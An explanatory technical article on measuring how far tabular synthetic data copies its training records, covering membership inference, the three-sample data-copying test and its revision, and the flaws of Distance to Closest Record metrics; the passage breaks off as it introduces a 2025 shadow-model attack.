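# Data plagiarism in generative models: measuring how far synthetic data copies its training records

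## What it means for a generator to copy its training records

Tabular synthetic data is a table of artificial records that a model produces after learning from a table of real ones. Each row stands for a person or an event, and each column for an attribute such as age, diagnosis or income. The model, or generator, estimates how each column varies and how the columns vary together, then draws new rows from that estimate. If it does this well, averages and correlations computed from the artificial table roughly match those from the real one. Some generators are fairly simple statistical models. Others are neural networks, including diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data step by step, and large language models that write each row as text.

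Organisations publish such tables mainly because law or ethics stops them from publishing the originals. In England, the Simulacrum uses artificial cancer patients to imitate the records of the National Disease Registration Service, so that researchers can write and test queries before they apply for the real data (Health Data Insight, *Background on the Simulacrum*). The Dutch cancer organisation IKNL offers a synthetic version of part of its breast cancer registry. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on synthetic tables (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), lists national statistical agencies, hospital systems and the financial sector among those now evaluating this kind of release. Some publishers make strong privacy promises. Health Data Insight states that nobody can use the Simulacrum to identify a real person, and IKNL says on its *Synthetic dataset* page that any similarity to an individual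 patient is coincidental.

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard example of the harm that can follow if such a promise fails. A hospital publishes a synthetic cancer data set, and an insurer wants to know whether a new applicant was among the real patients in the training data. All of those patients had cancer, so a "yes" reveals the applicant's diagnosis. The insurer only needs some sign that the applicant's presence in the training data changed the published table, and does not have to find the applicant's row there.

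### Duplicates, near-copies, memorisation and overfitting

An exact duplicate is a synthetic row that matches a training row in every column. Duplicates are easy to count but hard to interpret. A table that holds only sex, ten-year age band and tumour stage has perhaps 2 × 9 × 4 = 72 possible rows, so a generator that produces a thousand rows will duplicate real patients regardless of what it has learned. By contrast, a single duplicate would be alarming in a table of forty precise laboratory values.

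A near-copy differs from a training row in small ways. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) warns of synthetic rows that look altered but retain a real person's sensitive attributes: change a patient's age from 61 to 62, and her rare diagnosis is still there. To count near-copies one needs a distance between records and a rule for how close is too close. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use a rule based on nearest neighbours, meaning the training records at the smallest distance from a given output. An output x counts as memorised if

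‖x − x₁‖² ≤ c · ‖x − x₂‖²

where x₁ and x₂ are its nearest and second-nearest training records and c is a small constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1/9, for instance, the nearest record must be at most a third as far away as the runner-up.

Memorisation in the wider sense is a property of the model, regardless of which rows it outputs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes it as a model placing unusually high probability on specific sequences from its training data. A generator could therefore have memorised a patient's record that, by chance, never appears in the published sample. Researchers mostly study memorisation through outputs because they cannot usually locate the stored information inside the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024) found that memorised outputs were common in existing tabular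 diffusion models and that their share grew with the number of passes over the training data.

Overfitting ordinarily means that a model's error is much lower on its training records than on fresh ones. A model can copy its training records without overfitting in this sense, as an example from Buchanan and colleagues shows. A small model that stores some of its training records and can output nothing else has high error on fresh data, and also on the training set as a whole, because it lacks most of those records. The gap between the two errors is small, so a check for overfitting detects little even though every output is a copy. Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, uses "overfitting" differently, to describe a generator that places excess probability near its training records relative to the true population.

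That second sense is close to data-copying, where a generator's output lies systematically closer to the training records than fresh real data does. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2024) also call it data plagiarism in *Data Plagiarism Index*, and their index compares the numbers of synthetic and real records around a given person. "Plagiarism" is a statistical term here and implies no intent and no judgement about copyright or academic misconduct.

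### Why closeness needs a baseline

Suppose a hospital's dataset has one column, age. The table below compares two generators trained on the records of five patients, with five other patients from the same hospital left out of training. One generator is perfect, meaning its output amounts to a fresh draw from the hospital's patient population. The other mostly repeats its training records.

| | Ages | Mean distance to nearest training patient | Mean distance to nearest fresh patient |
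|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 22, 58, 60, 61, 63 | – | – |
| Fresh patients | 37, 59, 60, 62, 64 | – | – |
| Perfect generator | 30, 59, 61, 62, 63 | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Copying generator | 23, 58, 60, 61, 63 | 0.2 years | 3.4 years |

The perfect generator hits two training ages exactly, 61 and 63, and an auditor who looked only at the training patients might raise an alarm. But it also hits 59 and 62, the ages of two patients it never saw, and on average it is about as close to one group as to the other. The copying generator is far closer to its training patients. Most of that difference comes from one output, the 23-year-old, who is one year from a training patient and fourteen years from any fresh one. This near miss is better evidence of copying than the exact match at 61. (With five patients even this could be luck; a real audit needs hundreds or thousands of records.)

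A fixed distance cut-off is a poor test for copying because the expected distance to the nearest training record depends on density, which here means the share of the population per year of age. If n training patients are a random sample and the density around age x is p(x), a new patient of age x drawn from the same population is on average about 1/(2·n·p(x)) years from the nearest training patient. With 1,000 training patients and age measured to the day, that distance is 1/80 of a year, or under five days, at ages where each year holds 4% of patients, and a full year where each holds 0.05%. A cut-off of "closer than a month" would flag nearly everything a perfect generator produced at the crowded ages and miss a copy that was two months off at the sparse ones.

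The nearest-to-second-nearest rule adjusts for density, since both distances shrink where records are dense, but outputs can still satisfy it by chance. Where density is roughly even and c = 1/9, a perfect generator's output does so with probability (1/3)^d in d dimensions. That is one output in three for a single column, but about one in 59,000 for ten independent columns. Buchanan and colleagues ran their main simulations in 30 to 60 dimensions, where chance matches are negligible. The columns of a real table depend on each other, so the table behaves as if it had fewer dimensions than columns, and the formula doesn't directly give its chance rate.

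Fresh real data supplies that rate directly. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) searched synthetic text for identifying strings that were rare in the source data, such as phone numbers, and compared matches to people in the training data with matches to people held out of it. In a financial data set, 271 of 763 matches were what the paper calls phantoms, matches that would have been just as likely if the person's data had never entered training. Some phantoms arise because a generator has learned a general pattern, such as a common area code. Others may arise because a language model's earlier training data from the web included the held-out person's data. The auditor does not have to know the cause, because the held-out people serve as a control group and only the excess among training people counts as leakage. A comparison like this could test IKNL's appeal to coincidence.

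Golob and colleagues apply the same control to attacks that guess a person's hidden attributes, such as income, from a synthetic release. Most of the attackers' success came from population patterns that the release preserved, so the attacks would have worked about as well on people outside the training data. But two releases that exposed these outsiders equally could differ eightfold in how much they memorised, and a raw success rate would not have shown this difference.

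A full audit of this kind uses four sets of records:

- The **training set (T)** holds the real records that the generator learned from. Its records are the members.
- The **holdout set (H)** holds real records from the same population that the generator never saw. They serve as non-members when someone tests a measure.
- The **reference set (R)** holds further real records from the same population and provides the baseline for comparison.
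- The **synthetic set (S)** holds the generator's output.

Ward, Wang and Cheng obtain the first three by splitting one real data set into equal parts. H and R must be separate because, if the baseline R contained the non-members being tested, each would have a match there at distance zero, and the measure would distinguish members from non-members for a reason unrelated to the generator. The researchers also assume that an attacker holds R. This is pessimistic but not far-fetched, since R could come from a leaked file, older data, a competitor's records or public sources, and an insurer has records of its own.

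### The membership inference game

Researchers turn the insurer's question into a game between a challenger, who plays the data publisher, and an adversary. Ward sets out one version as follows.

1. The challenger draws T from the population, trains a generator on it and produces S.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a test record x* from T; on the other, the challenger draws x* afresh from the population.
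3. The adversary receives x*.
4. Using whatever other information the rules allow, the adversary guesses whether x* came from T.
5. The adversary wins if the guess is right.

If a perfect generator's output is independent of which people were in the training set T, no adversary can guess membership more accurately than a coin flip. In practice, organisers use a balanced list of members and non-members instead of flipping a coin for each record. For each model in the *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), a public contest on synthetic tables, exactly half of the test records were members and half came from a holdout set.

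The adversary usually computes a score f(x*) and answers "member" when it exceeds a threshold γ. A simple score is the distance from x* to its nearest synthetic record with a minus sign in front, so that closer records score higher. A lower threshold catches more members and also accuses more non-members, so researchers need ways to judge a score across thresholds. Here are two attacks on the same ten people, five members (M) and five non-members (N), in order from the highest score to the lowest:

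| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | M | M | N | N | M | M | N | M | N | N |
| Attack B | N | M | M | M | M | N | N | M | N | N |

The AUC (area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives) is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, with ties counting half. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. In attack A, the members outscore 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 non-members, which makes 18 pairs and an AUC of 18/25 = 0.72. In attack B, the counts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, so the AUC is again 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

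The two attacks nevertheless pose different threats. If the insurer refuses to accuse any non-member, attack A still identifies two of the five members, a true positive rate of 40% at a false positive rate of zero. Attack B identifies nobody, because a non-member has the top score. If the insurer tolerates one false accusation in five, attack A stays at 40% and attack B rises to 80%. Privacy researchers care most about low false positive rates, since an attacker who is almost certain about a few people can already do harm. They often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, which takes hundreds or thousands of non-members to estimate.

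*Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong result from attacks on synthetic profiles of gene activity in cancer patients. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.8951 and found 59.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. In a balanced game, where half the candidates are members, about 98% of the people it flagged would be members. But if only 100 in every 100,000 of the insurer's applicants were in the training data, the same attack would flag about 60 of them along with about 1,000 others, so only about 6% of the people it flagged would be members.

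### What the attacker can see

The threat model defines what information the adversary has. In a no-box attack, the adversary has the published table S and perhaps a reference set R, but no access to the generator and no knowledge of how it works. Some researchers call the version with a reference set "calibrated". The insurer is in this position.

In a shadow-model attack, the adversary also knows what kind of generator the publisher used. The adversary can therefore train imitations on the reference data, some with the target person included and some without, and learn how that person's presence changes the output. By Ward's count, an audit takes (number of test records + 1) × (number of imitations) training runs, so 1,000 test records and 50 imitations would need 50,050 runs. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes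 a data owner who must check a new release every week, drawn from billions of records, and cannot wait for so many models to train. Ward adds that a publisher can defeat such attacks by keeping the generator's design secret, so he treats no-box attacks as the realistic test. This argument seems weaker for a public body that documents its methods, or where an attacker could try the few most popular generators in turn.

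A white-box adversary has the trained model. Ward and colleagues point out in *Synth-MIA* that papers label adversaries inconsistently. A "black-box" attacker knows the type of generator in some papers but not in others. Two published AUCs are comparable only if the attackers had the same information.

Under any threat model, a better attack might succeed where one has failed, so some publishers want a guarantee that covers every attack. A randomised generator G is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs, Pr[G(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[G(D′) ∈ A]. This means one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 when ε = 10.

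## The 2020 three-sample test for data-copying and its 2023 revision

The classical check for overfitting compares the likelihood, or probability density, that a model assigns to its training records with the likelihood it assigns to fresh ones. Many neural generators do not allow this comparison. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which decodes random codes into data, gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce output that a second network cannot distinguish from real data, gives no likelihood. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) therefore introduced a test that needs only samples: the training set T, the synthetic set S and a reference set R of fresh real records.

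### Comparing two sets of distances

Let d(x) be the distance from a record x to its nearest neighbour in T, the same quantity that a common privacy measure, Distance to Closest Record, uses. Pick one synthetic record s and one fresh real record r at random, and define

Δ = Pr[d(s) > d(r)].

For a perfect generator, Δ is 1/2 because s and r come from the same population. Meehan and colleagues define data-copying as Δ < 1/2 in some region of the data space, which means the synthetic record is the closer of the two more than half the time in that region.

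The definition depends on how often synthetic records are closer, not on how much closer they are. In the earlier five-patient example, the fresh 37-year-old is fifteen years from the nearest training patient and would dominate a comparison of mean distances, but under this definition that patient counts the same as any other distant record.

To estimate Δ from m synthetic and n fresh records, one sorts all m + n distances and adds up the ranks of the synthetic ones. If that sum is W, then

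U = W − m(m + 1)/2

is the number of synthetic–fresh pairs in which the synthetic record is farther from T. This is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, and U/(mn) estimates Δ. (The AUC is the same kind of pair count, made with attack scores in place of distances.) If Δ = 1/2 because the two sets of distances have the same distribution, U has mean mn/2 and variance mn(m + n + 1)/12, which gives the z-score

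Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

A score far below zero indicates copying. A score far above zero indicates underfitting: the synthetic records are farther from the training set than real ones should be. Here is a toy sample with five distances in each set:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to T | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
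| Record from | S | S | R | S | R | S | R | S | R | R |

The synthetic ranks sum to 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 21, so U = 21 − 15 = 6. The synthetic record is farther away in 6 of the 25 pairs, so the estimate of Δ is 0.24. The mean of U is 12.5 and its standard deviation is √(25 × 11/12) ≈ 4.79, so Z ≈ −1.36.

A standard normal variable falls that low 8.7% of the time, but 28 of the 252 possible orderings of five S's and five R's, or 11.1%, have U at 6 or below. The normal approximation is poor for such small sets, and Meehan and colleagues ask for more than 20 records in each.

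Z also grows in magnitude with the amount of data. If Δ stayed at 0.24, 50 records in each set would give a Z of about −4.5, and 500 would give about −14.2. Z therefore measures the strength of the evidence for copying but is a poor measure of how severe the copying is. The formulas also assume that no two distances are equal. Tables with mostly categorical columns produce many ties, so an auditor would have to count each tie as half and correct the variance.

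### Cells, and the difference from over-representation

Suppose a generator reproduces its younger training patients and badly distorts the older ones. The young synthetic patients are too close to T, the old ones are too far away, and Δ over the whole table can come out at 1/2. To prevent this, Meehan and colleagues divide the data space into cells with k-means, an algorithm that groups the training records around k centres. They compute Z in every cell that holds enough synthetic records, then average:

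C_T = Σ P(c)·Z(c) / Σ P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the fresh records that fall in cell c.

This average does not quite match the definition, which counts copying in any one region as copying. Two equally weighted cells that score −4 and +4 average to zero, so an auditor should look at the individual cells too.

Over-representation is a different fault. A generator over-represents a region if the share of its output that falls there is much greater than the region's share of the population. Meehan and colleagues give two examples to separate it from copying:

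- The population is an equal mixture of two Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters), and the generator models one of them perfectly and ignores the other. It over-represents the first cluster without copying anyone.
- The generator draws training records at random, with replacement, and outputs them unchanged. Every output is a copy, but each region gets about its proper share.

In the first example, if the modelled cluster is the tighter of the two, the outputs are nearer to T than a typical fresh record is, so the global test returns a negative score although the generator has copied nothing. Testing within cells corrects this if k-means separates the two clusters, but the same problem can arise inside a cell.

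### Results on artificial points, digits and photographs

The first experiments used "moons", a standard artificial data set of points along two interlocking crescents. The generator was a kernel density estimator (KDE), which places a small Gaussian of width σ on each training point and samples from the sum. Changing σ changes how closely the samples copy the training data. When σ is near zero, the KDE returns training points almost unchanged. It fits fresh data best when σ is about 0.13, and higher values blur the crescents.

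Three standard quality scores failed to detect the copying. The Fréchet distance, which underlies the image score FID, compares means and covariances. A binning score compares the shares of points in different cells, and precision–recall curves compare how well each distribution covers the other. All three gave nearly the same result for the best-fitting KDE as for KDEs that returned their training points, because a resampled training set has almost the same aggregate properties as the original. The kernel maximum mean discrepancy also failed, even though Meehan and colleagues gave it the fresh sample. The result of a two-sample nearest-neighbour test changed only slightly. C_T was close to zero for the best-fitting KDE, fell sharply when σ was lower and rose sharply when it was higher.

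The next data set was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Distances between raw pixels correspond poorly to what people see, so the researchers first used a separate neural network to convert each image to 64 numbers. C_T again separated copying KDEs from blurred ones, but it wrongly rated the best-fitting KDE as slightly overfit. The nearest-neighbour test did worse, giving its best scores to the KDEs that copied most. It had to compare 10,000 outputs with only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so most of the copied images were missing from the comparison.

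They also trained twenty VAEs of increasing size on MNIST. C_T fell from well above zero to well below it as the models grew, and the models that best fitted unseen digits scored near zero. A single overall score can hide differences between cells. VAE output scored −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another, showing copying in one part of the data and underfitting in another.

The largest test used BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers had only one trained model, so they varied its truncation threshold, which limits how extreme its random inputs can be. Lower thresholds give cleaner but less varied pictures. For photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, C_T stayed well below zero until the threshold was almost at its maximum, while FID scores indicated that the generated and real pictures were roughly similar overall.

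This evidence is weaker than the MNIST results. Each class had only 50 fresh images, enough for three cells. The cells shown as examples of copying scored −1.46 for coffee and −1.00 for soap bubbles, and a perfect generator would score −1.46 or lower about 7% of the time.

### Copying that the cells miss

*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2020 paper, describes a generator built to defeat the original test. The researchers drew 2,000 training points from the moons data and picked 20 of them. With probability ρ, the generator output one of those 20 with a tiny random shift. Otherwise it output a new point from the population with a much larger shift. These heavily shifted points were farther from T than real points were, so they offset the copies in the test, even within small cells.

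The table gives median p-values over ten runs. A p-value here is the chance that a perfect generator would produce evidence of copying at least as strong as that observed. For the 2020 test, the researchers used the lowest score in any cell, which is more likely to detect local copying than C_T.

| Method | Perfect generator | ρ = 10% | ρ = 20% | ρ = 30% | ρ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 test, 1 cell | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
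| 2020 test, 5 cells | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 2020 test, 10 cells | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 2020 test, 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 2023 method | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At the usual 0.05 level, the 2020 test missed the copying when it made up 10% or 20% of the output, regardless of the number of cells. Using more cells helped but made false alarms more likely. With 20 cells, even the perfect generator had a median p-value of 0.035, about what chance alone would produce, since the smallest of 20 independent chance p-values has a median of about 0.034. An auditor who relies on the lowest p-value among the cells has to correct for the number of cells.

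### Copying as excess output around a training record

The 2023 paper replaces cells with balls centred on individual training records. For a ball B, let P(B) be the share of the population inside it and Q(B) the share of the generator's output. A synthetic record x′ is a (λ, γ)-copy of a training record x if there is a ball B centred on x such that

- x′ lies in B,
- Q(B) ≥ λ·P(B), and
- P(B) ≤ γ.

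The auditor chooses λ, which is greater than 1 and sets how overrepresented a ball must be in the generator's output, and γ, which keeps the ball small. In the moons experiment, λ was 20 and γ was 1/4,000. With those settings, if a ball holds one in 10,000 of the population, the generator must place at least one in 500 of its outputs there before the outputs in that ball count as copies.

The data-copy rate is the share of outputs that copy a training record. A perfect generator has a rate of 0, because Q(B) always equals P(B). A generator that resamples its training set has a rate of 1 if the population is continuous, because the ball around any training record can shrink until it holds almost none of the population and still contains that record's copies. Unlike Z, the rate directly measures how much the generator copies, and underfitting elsewhere can't offset the copying.

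However, this definition no longer fully distinguishes copying from over-representation. Suppose one clinic treats 4% of a hospital's patients, who occupy their own region of the data space, and a generator models these patients perfectly but produces nobody else. The generator then gives every small ball in that region 25 times its true probability. With λ = 20, outputs in small balls around training patients would count as copies, even though the generator has learned nothing about any particular patient.

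The definition also misses some copying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of an image generator that applies a colour filter to its training images. The filtered images are far from the originals in pixel space, so the method would not detect them.

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, point to another gap in the definition. The real distribution can itself concentrate on one item, as when many copies of a famous artwork circulate. A model that reproduces the artwork at its true frequency has Q(B) = P(B), so its output contains no (λ, γ)-copies. Ross and colleagues argue that a company would still call this memorisation if the item were private or trademarked. For membership inference, the definition seems right to exclude this case, for the same reason that phantom matches do not count as leakage.

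### Estimating the rate

The 2023 algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a very large number of synthetic records (200,000 in the moons experiment).
2. Around each training record, find the largest ball that appears to satisfy both conditions on P(B) and Q(B). It is enough to check the radii at which another synthetic record enters the ball.
3. Draw new synthetic records and report the share that fall inside at least one of these balls.

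Q(B) is easy to estimate because anyone with the generator can produce more output, but P(B) is harder. With 2,000 training records and γ = 1/4,000, a qualifying ball would hold half a record on average, too few to estimate P(B) by counting. The algorithm instead counts the training records in a larger ball and scales the result down, assuming that a small ball's share of the population is proportional to r^k, where r is the ball's radius and k is the number of dimensions in which the data really varies. If k = 2 and a ball of radius 1 holds 400 of the 2,000 records, or 20%, a ball of radius 1/40 should hold about 0.2 × (1/40)² = 1/8,000 of the population. Because this estimate comes from T, the algorithm does not need a separate reference set.

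Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a population "regular" if this power law becomes accurate in small enough balls. More exactly, for any tolerance ε there must be a share p_ε such that the law holds to within a factor of 1 + ε/3 in every ball containing at most p_ε of the population. Data spread continuously over a smooth, bounded surface qualifies. For a regular population with d columns, they prove that a number of training records of the order of

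d·ln(d/(δ·ε·p_ε)) / (ε²·p_ε)

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated rate is then within ε of the true one, after allowing λ and γ to shift by a factor of 1 + ε.

The auditor usually doesn't know p_ε, so she can't use the theorem to calculate how many records she needs. It guarantees only that the method works given enough of them. A better algorithm can't avoid the dependence on smoothness, because the paper also proves that every detector needs at least on the order of 1/p_ε records for some populations, and p_ε can be arbitrarily small.

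Hospitals and statistical agencies publish tables in which many people share a row, such as the earlier table of sex, age band and tumour stage. A ball around such a row contains all of those people however small its radius, so the power law fails and the guarantee does not apply. Neither the 2020 nor the 2023 paper tested its method on such a table.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained the very low p-values in the moons experiment by running the algorithm on 1,000 new training sets with a perfect generator. They could do this because they had unlimited data from the population, which auditors don't have. Ross and colleagues also judge the method intractable at the scale of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on billions of pictures.

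### Low scores without copying

The 2020 score remains in use. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the global version to generators of 3D objects, using a distance that compares silhouettes from ten viewpoints. For chairs, scores ranged from −7.02, for a model that produced near-replicas of training chairs, to +9.25, for one whose chairs were clearly new. Because poorly generated chairs also score above zero, Pu and colleagues compare scores only between models of similar quality.

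The choice of distance measure can change the conclusion. In another of their experiments, the same image generator scored +8.58 when one neural network measured the similarity of pictures and −8.71 with another.

A more basic objection is that Z can be negative for reasons other than copying. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, computed C_T for 13 generators of small photographs. With most similarity measures, C_T fell as the share of copied pictures rose, as it should. They then replaced the training set with test pictures the generators had never seen, and the scores hardly changed. Stein and colleagues suspect that C_T mostly reflects a loss of variety and recommend searching for copied pictures directly.

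Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, isolated the problem in a simulation. They drew 200 training points and 200 fresh ones from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Three generators drew from Gaussians of different widths without using the training set. A fourth copied a fifth of its output from the training set, with a little noise added.

| Generator | Mean distance from output to T | Z | Swap test p-value |
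|---|---|---|---|
| Width 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Width 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Width 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Width 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

Fresh points were 2.14 from T on average. The narrow generator scored much lower than the one that actually copied, because points near the middle of a Gaussian are close to the training points. They are equally close to the fresh points, but the 2020 test does not measure that distance. The same effect may explain some of the BigGAN result, since a low truncation threshold also narrows the output.

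The swap test in the last column removes this error. It pools the training and fresh points, relabels them at random many times, and checks whether the outputs are closer to the actual training points than to points randomly labelled as training. In this simulation, Majhi and Bagchi measured closeness by the share of outputs whose nearest real point was a training point. If the training and fresh sets are a random split of the same data, a generator that has learned nothing about particular training points will pass at the expected rate. The test works with any statistic, including Z.

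They then tried both versions on image generators, 24 of which reproduced essentially nothing and 4 of which copied heavily. Of the 24, Z flagged 10 with the normal approximation and 5 with the swap test. A simple count of near-duplicates, also under the swap test, flagged none. All three methods flagged the 4 that copied heavily. The count was also better at finding rare copies, since it detected copying in every run when 10 of 500 outputs were copies, while Z needed about 50 copies to detect it reliably.

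Majhi and Bagchi do not regard the 5 remaining alarms as statistical errors, because those generators' outputs were biased towards their training images, though they reproduced none of them. Someone looking for copied images can ignore this bias, but it could help an attacker work out who was in the training data. Ward and colleagues adapted the idea of data-copying to single records for this kind of attack.

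## Distance to Closest Record and the 2025 experiment that tested it

The three-sample test uses the full set of distances between synthetic records and the training set. Companies that sell synthetic tables, and many researchers who design generators, use simpler summaries of these distances, usually called Distance to Closest Record (DCR). They present a good result as evidence that a table protects the people in its training data. In 2025 researchers tested this claim with a strong membership inference attack and found that tables that had passed the DCR check still left people at high risk.

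### What the measures compute, and what a perfect generator would score

Let d_T(x) be the three-sample test's distance from a record x to the training set T, and d_H(x) the same distance to the holdout set H. In this literature, H usually supplies the baseline, with no separate reference set. For tables that mix numbers and categories, *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual distance as the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns plus the number of categorical columns in which two records differ.

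The simplest summary averages over all synthetic records s:

mean DCR = (1/|S|) · Σ d_T(s).

Researchers use Distance to Closest Record (DCR) to compare generators and take a higher value to mean more privacy. But a perfect generator has the same mean DCR as fresh real data. A value above that only means that the synthetic records are farther from the training records than fresh real records are, and random noise would score highest.

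Companies more often use a pass/fail test. They find the 5th percentile of the distances, below which the closest 5% of records lie, and pass the table if

5th percentile of d_T(s) over S ≥ 5th percentile of d_T(h) over H.

If S and H are the same size and no distances tie, a perfect generator, whose output is a fresh sample, passes half the time by chance. A generator whose output is slightly too far from everything almost always passes, so a little inaccuracy improves the chance of passing. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) also warn in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that results can vary widely between samples from the same trained model.

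Two other tests often accompany this one. The identical match share (IMS) is the proportion of synthetic records that exactly match a training record, and the table passes if this is no higher than the same proportion for holdout records. The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) is a record's distance to its nearest training record divided by its distance to the second nearest, as in Buchanan and colleagues' rule for memorised outputs. Its test also compares 5th percentiles. Where the density of records is roughly even, a perfect generator's 5th-percentile NNDR is 0.05 for one column and about 0.74 for ten independent columns, so no fixed cut-off would suit both.

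A percentile can hide a small number of copies. Suppose 4% of a synthetic table consists of exact copies. The 5th percentile of distances for the whole table is then roughly the 1st percentile for the other 96%, and the table still passes the DCR test if the generator has blurred those records enough. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, gave an extreme example using artificial two-column data. Their table contained every outlier in T, shifted imperceptibly, along with one central point repeated five times as often as there were training records. It passed all three tests. An exact copy of H, whose distances to T are by definition the holdout distances, also passed, although publishing it would expose half of the real records.

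The DCR share compares the two real sets directly:

DCR share = (number of s in S with d_T(s) < d_H(s)) / |S|.

Majhi and Bagchi used this statistic in their swap test. Its chance level depends on the sizes of the training set T and the holdout set H. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records and trains a generator on 8,000 of them. If the generator is perfect, a synthetic record and the 10,000 real ones are all independent draws from the same population, so each real record is equally likely to be the nearest. The nearest is therefore in T with probability 8,000/10,000 = 0.8. In general, the chance level is |T|/(|T| + |H|), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive by the same argument in *Creation begins with understanding*. The commonly quoted target of 0.5 is right only when the two sets are the same size, so an auditor who applied it to this hospital would wrongly conclude that a perfect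 generator had copied severely.

If a generator copies a fraction c of its output exactly and produces the rest perfectly, its DCR share is c + (1 − c)·|T|/(|T| + |H|):

| Split of real records, T to H | Perfect generator | 10% copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 80:20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 90:10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues subtract the chance level and set negative results to zero. A perfect generator then scores about zero, but the maximum score still depends on the split. A generator that copied everything would score 0.3 on a 70:30 split and 0.1 on a 90:10 split. They use both splits and average the scores across data sets, so the same amount of copying counts three times as much in some data sets as in others. Dividing the excess by |H|/(|T| + |H|) would correct this and recover c.

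Ties are also a problem, because the formula treats a synthetic record that is equally far from both sets as if its nearest neighbour were in H. In a table with only a few categories, many records tie at distance zero, so a generator could copy heavily while its DCR share stayed below the chance level. Choosing the nearest neighbour at random from all the tied real records fixes this.

Two related scores need no holdout set, because they use distances within T as the baseline. Authenticity is the share of synthetic records that are farther from their nearest training record than that record is from its own nearest neighbour in T. A perfect generator scores well below 1. With a single continuous column, a fresh record fails this test if it is closer to its nearest training record than that record is to the next training record on its other side, which happens two times in three. Authenticity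 is therefore 1/3, and rises towards 1/2 as the number of independent columns grows.

The other score, ε-identifiability, measures the share of training records that are closer to a synthetic record than to any other training record, and requires that share to stay below ε. This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy. For a perfect generator, each of the |S| synthetic records and the |T| − 1 other training records is equally likely to be the nearest, so the expected share is |S|/(|S| + |T| − 1). That is about half when the two tables are the same size. If the publisher releases ten times as many synthetic records as there are training records, the expected share rises to about 91%, even though the generator has not copied any training records.

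### Who relies on them

Ganev and De Cristofaro's 2023 paper includes a survey of twelve synthetic-data companies. Seven used DCR, five offered no differential privacy, and almost all claimed to comply with data protection laws. In 2026 they still wrote that half of the leading vendors rely on distance-based measures alone, but that figure comes from the earlier survey. They add that the European Commission used such measures to assess synthetic records of cancer patients. They also report that several recent papers at leading machine-learning conferences, on diffusion and language-model generators, base their privacy claims only on DCR. They say large technology companies have not adopted these measures.

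New research still uses DCR. Li and colleagues have a language model write a program that generates the table, and they measure memorisation with their adjusted DCR share. *TabKDE* (Alishahi, Zheng and colleagues, University of Utah and Visa Research, 2026) builds DCR into the generator itself. The method splits the training data at random many times and records the distances from one part to the other. To make a synthetic record, the generator picks a training record and moves it by a distance drawn from those recorded. An ordinary DCR would be weak evidence of privacy for such a generator, since its designers set the typical distance in advance.

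### The 2025 experiment

Yao and colleagues tested three established generators. IndHist draws every column independently, Baynet models the dependence between columns with a network of conditional probabilities, and CTGAN is a generative adversarial network for tables. They ran each on three data sets: Adult, a sample from the 1994 US census; Bank, from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign; and a sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. They produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables from the nine combinations of generator and data set.

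They used a shadow-model attack that targets one person at a time:

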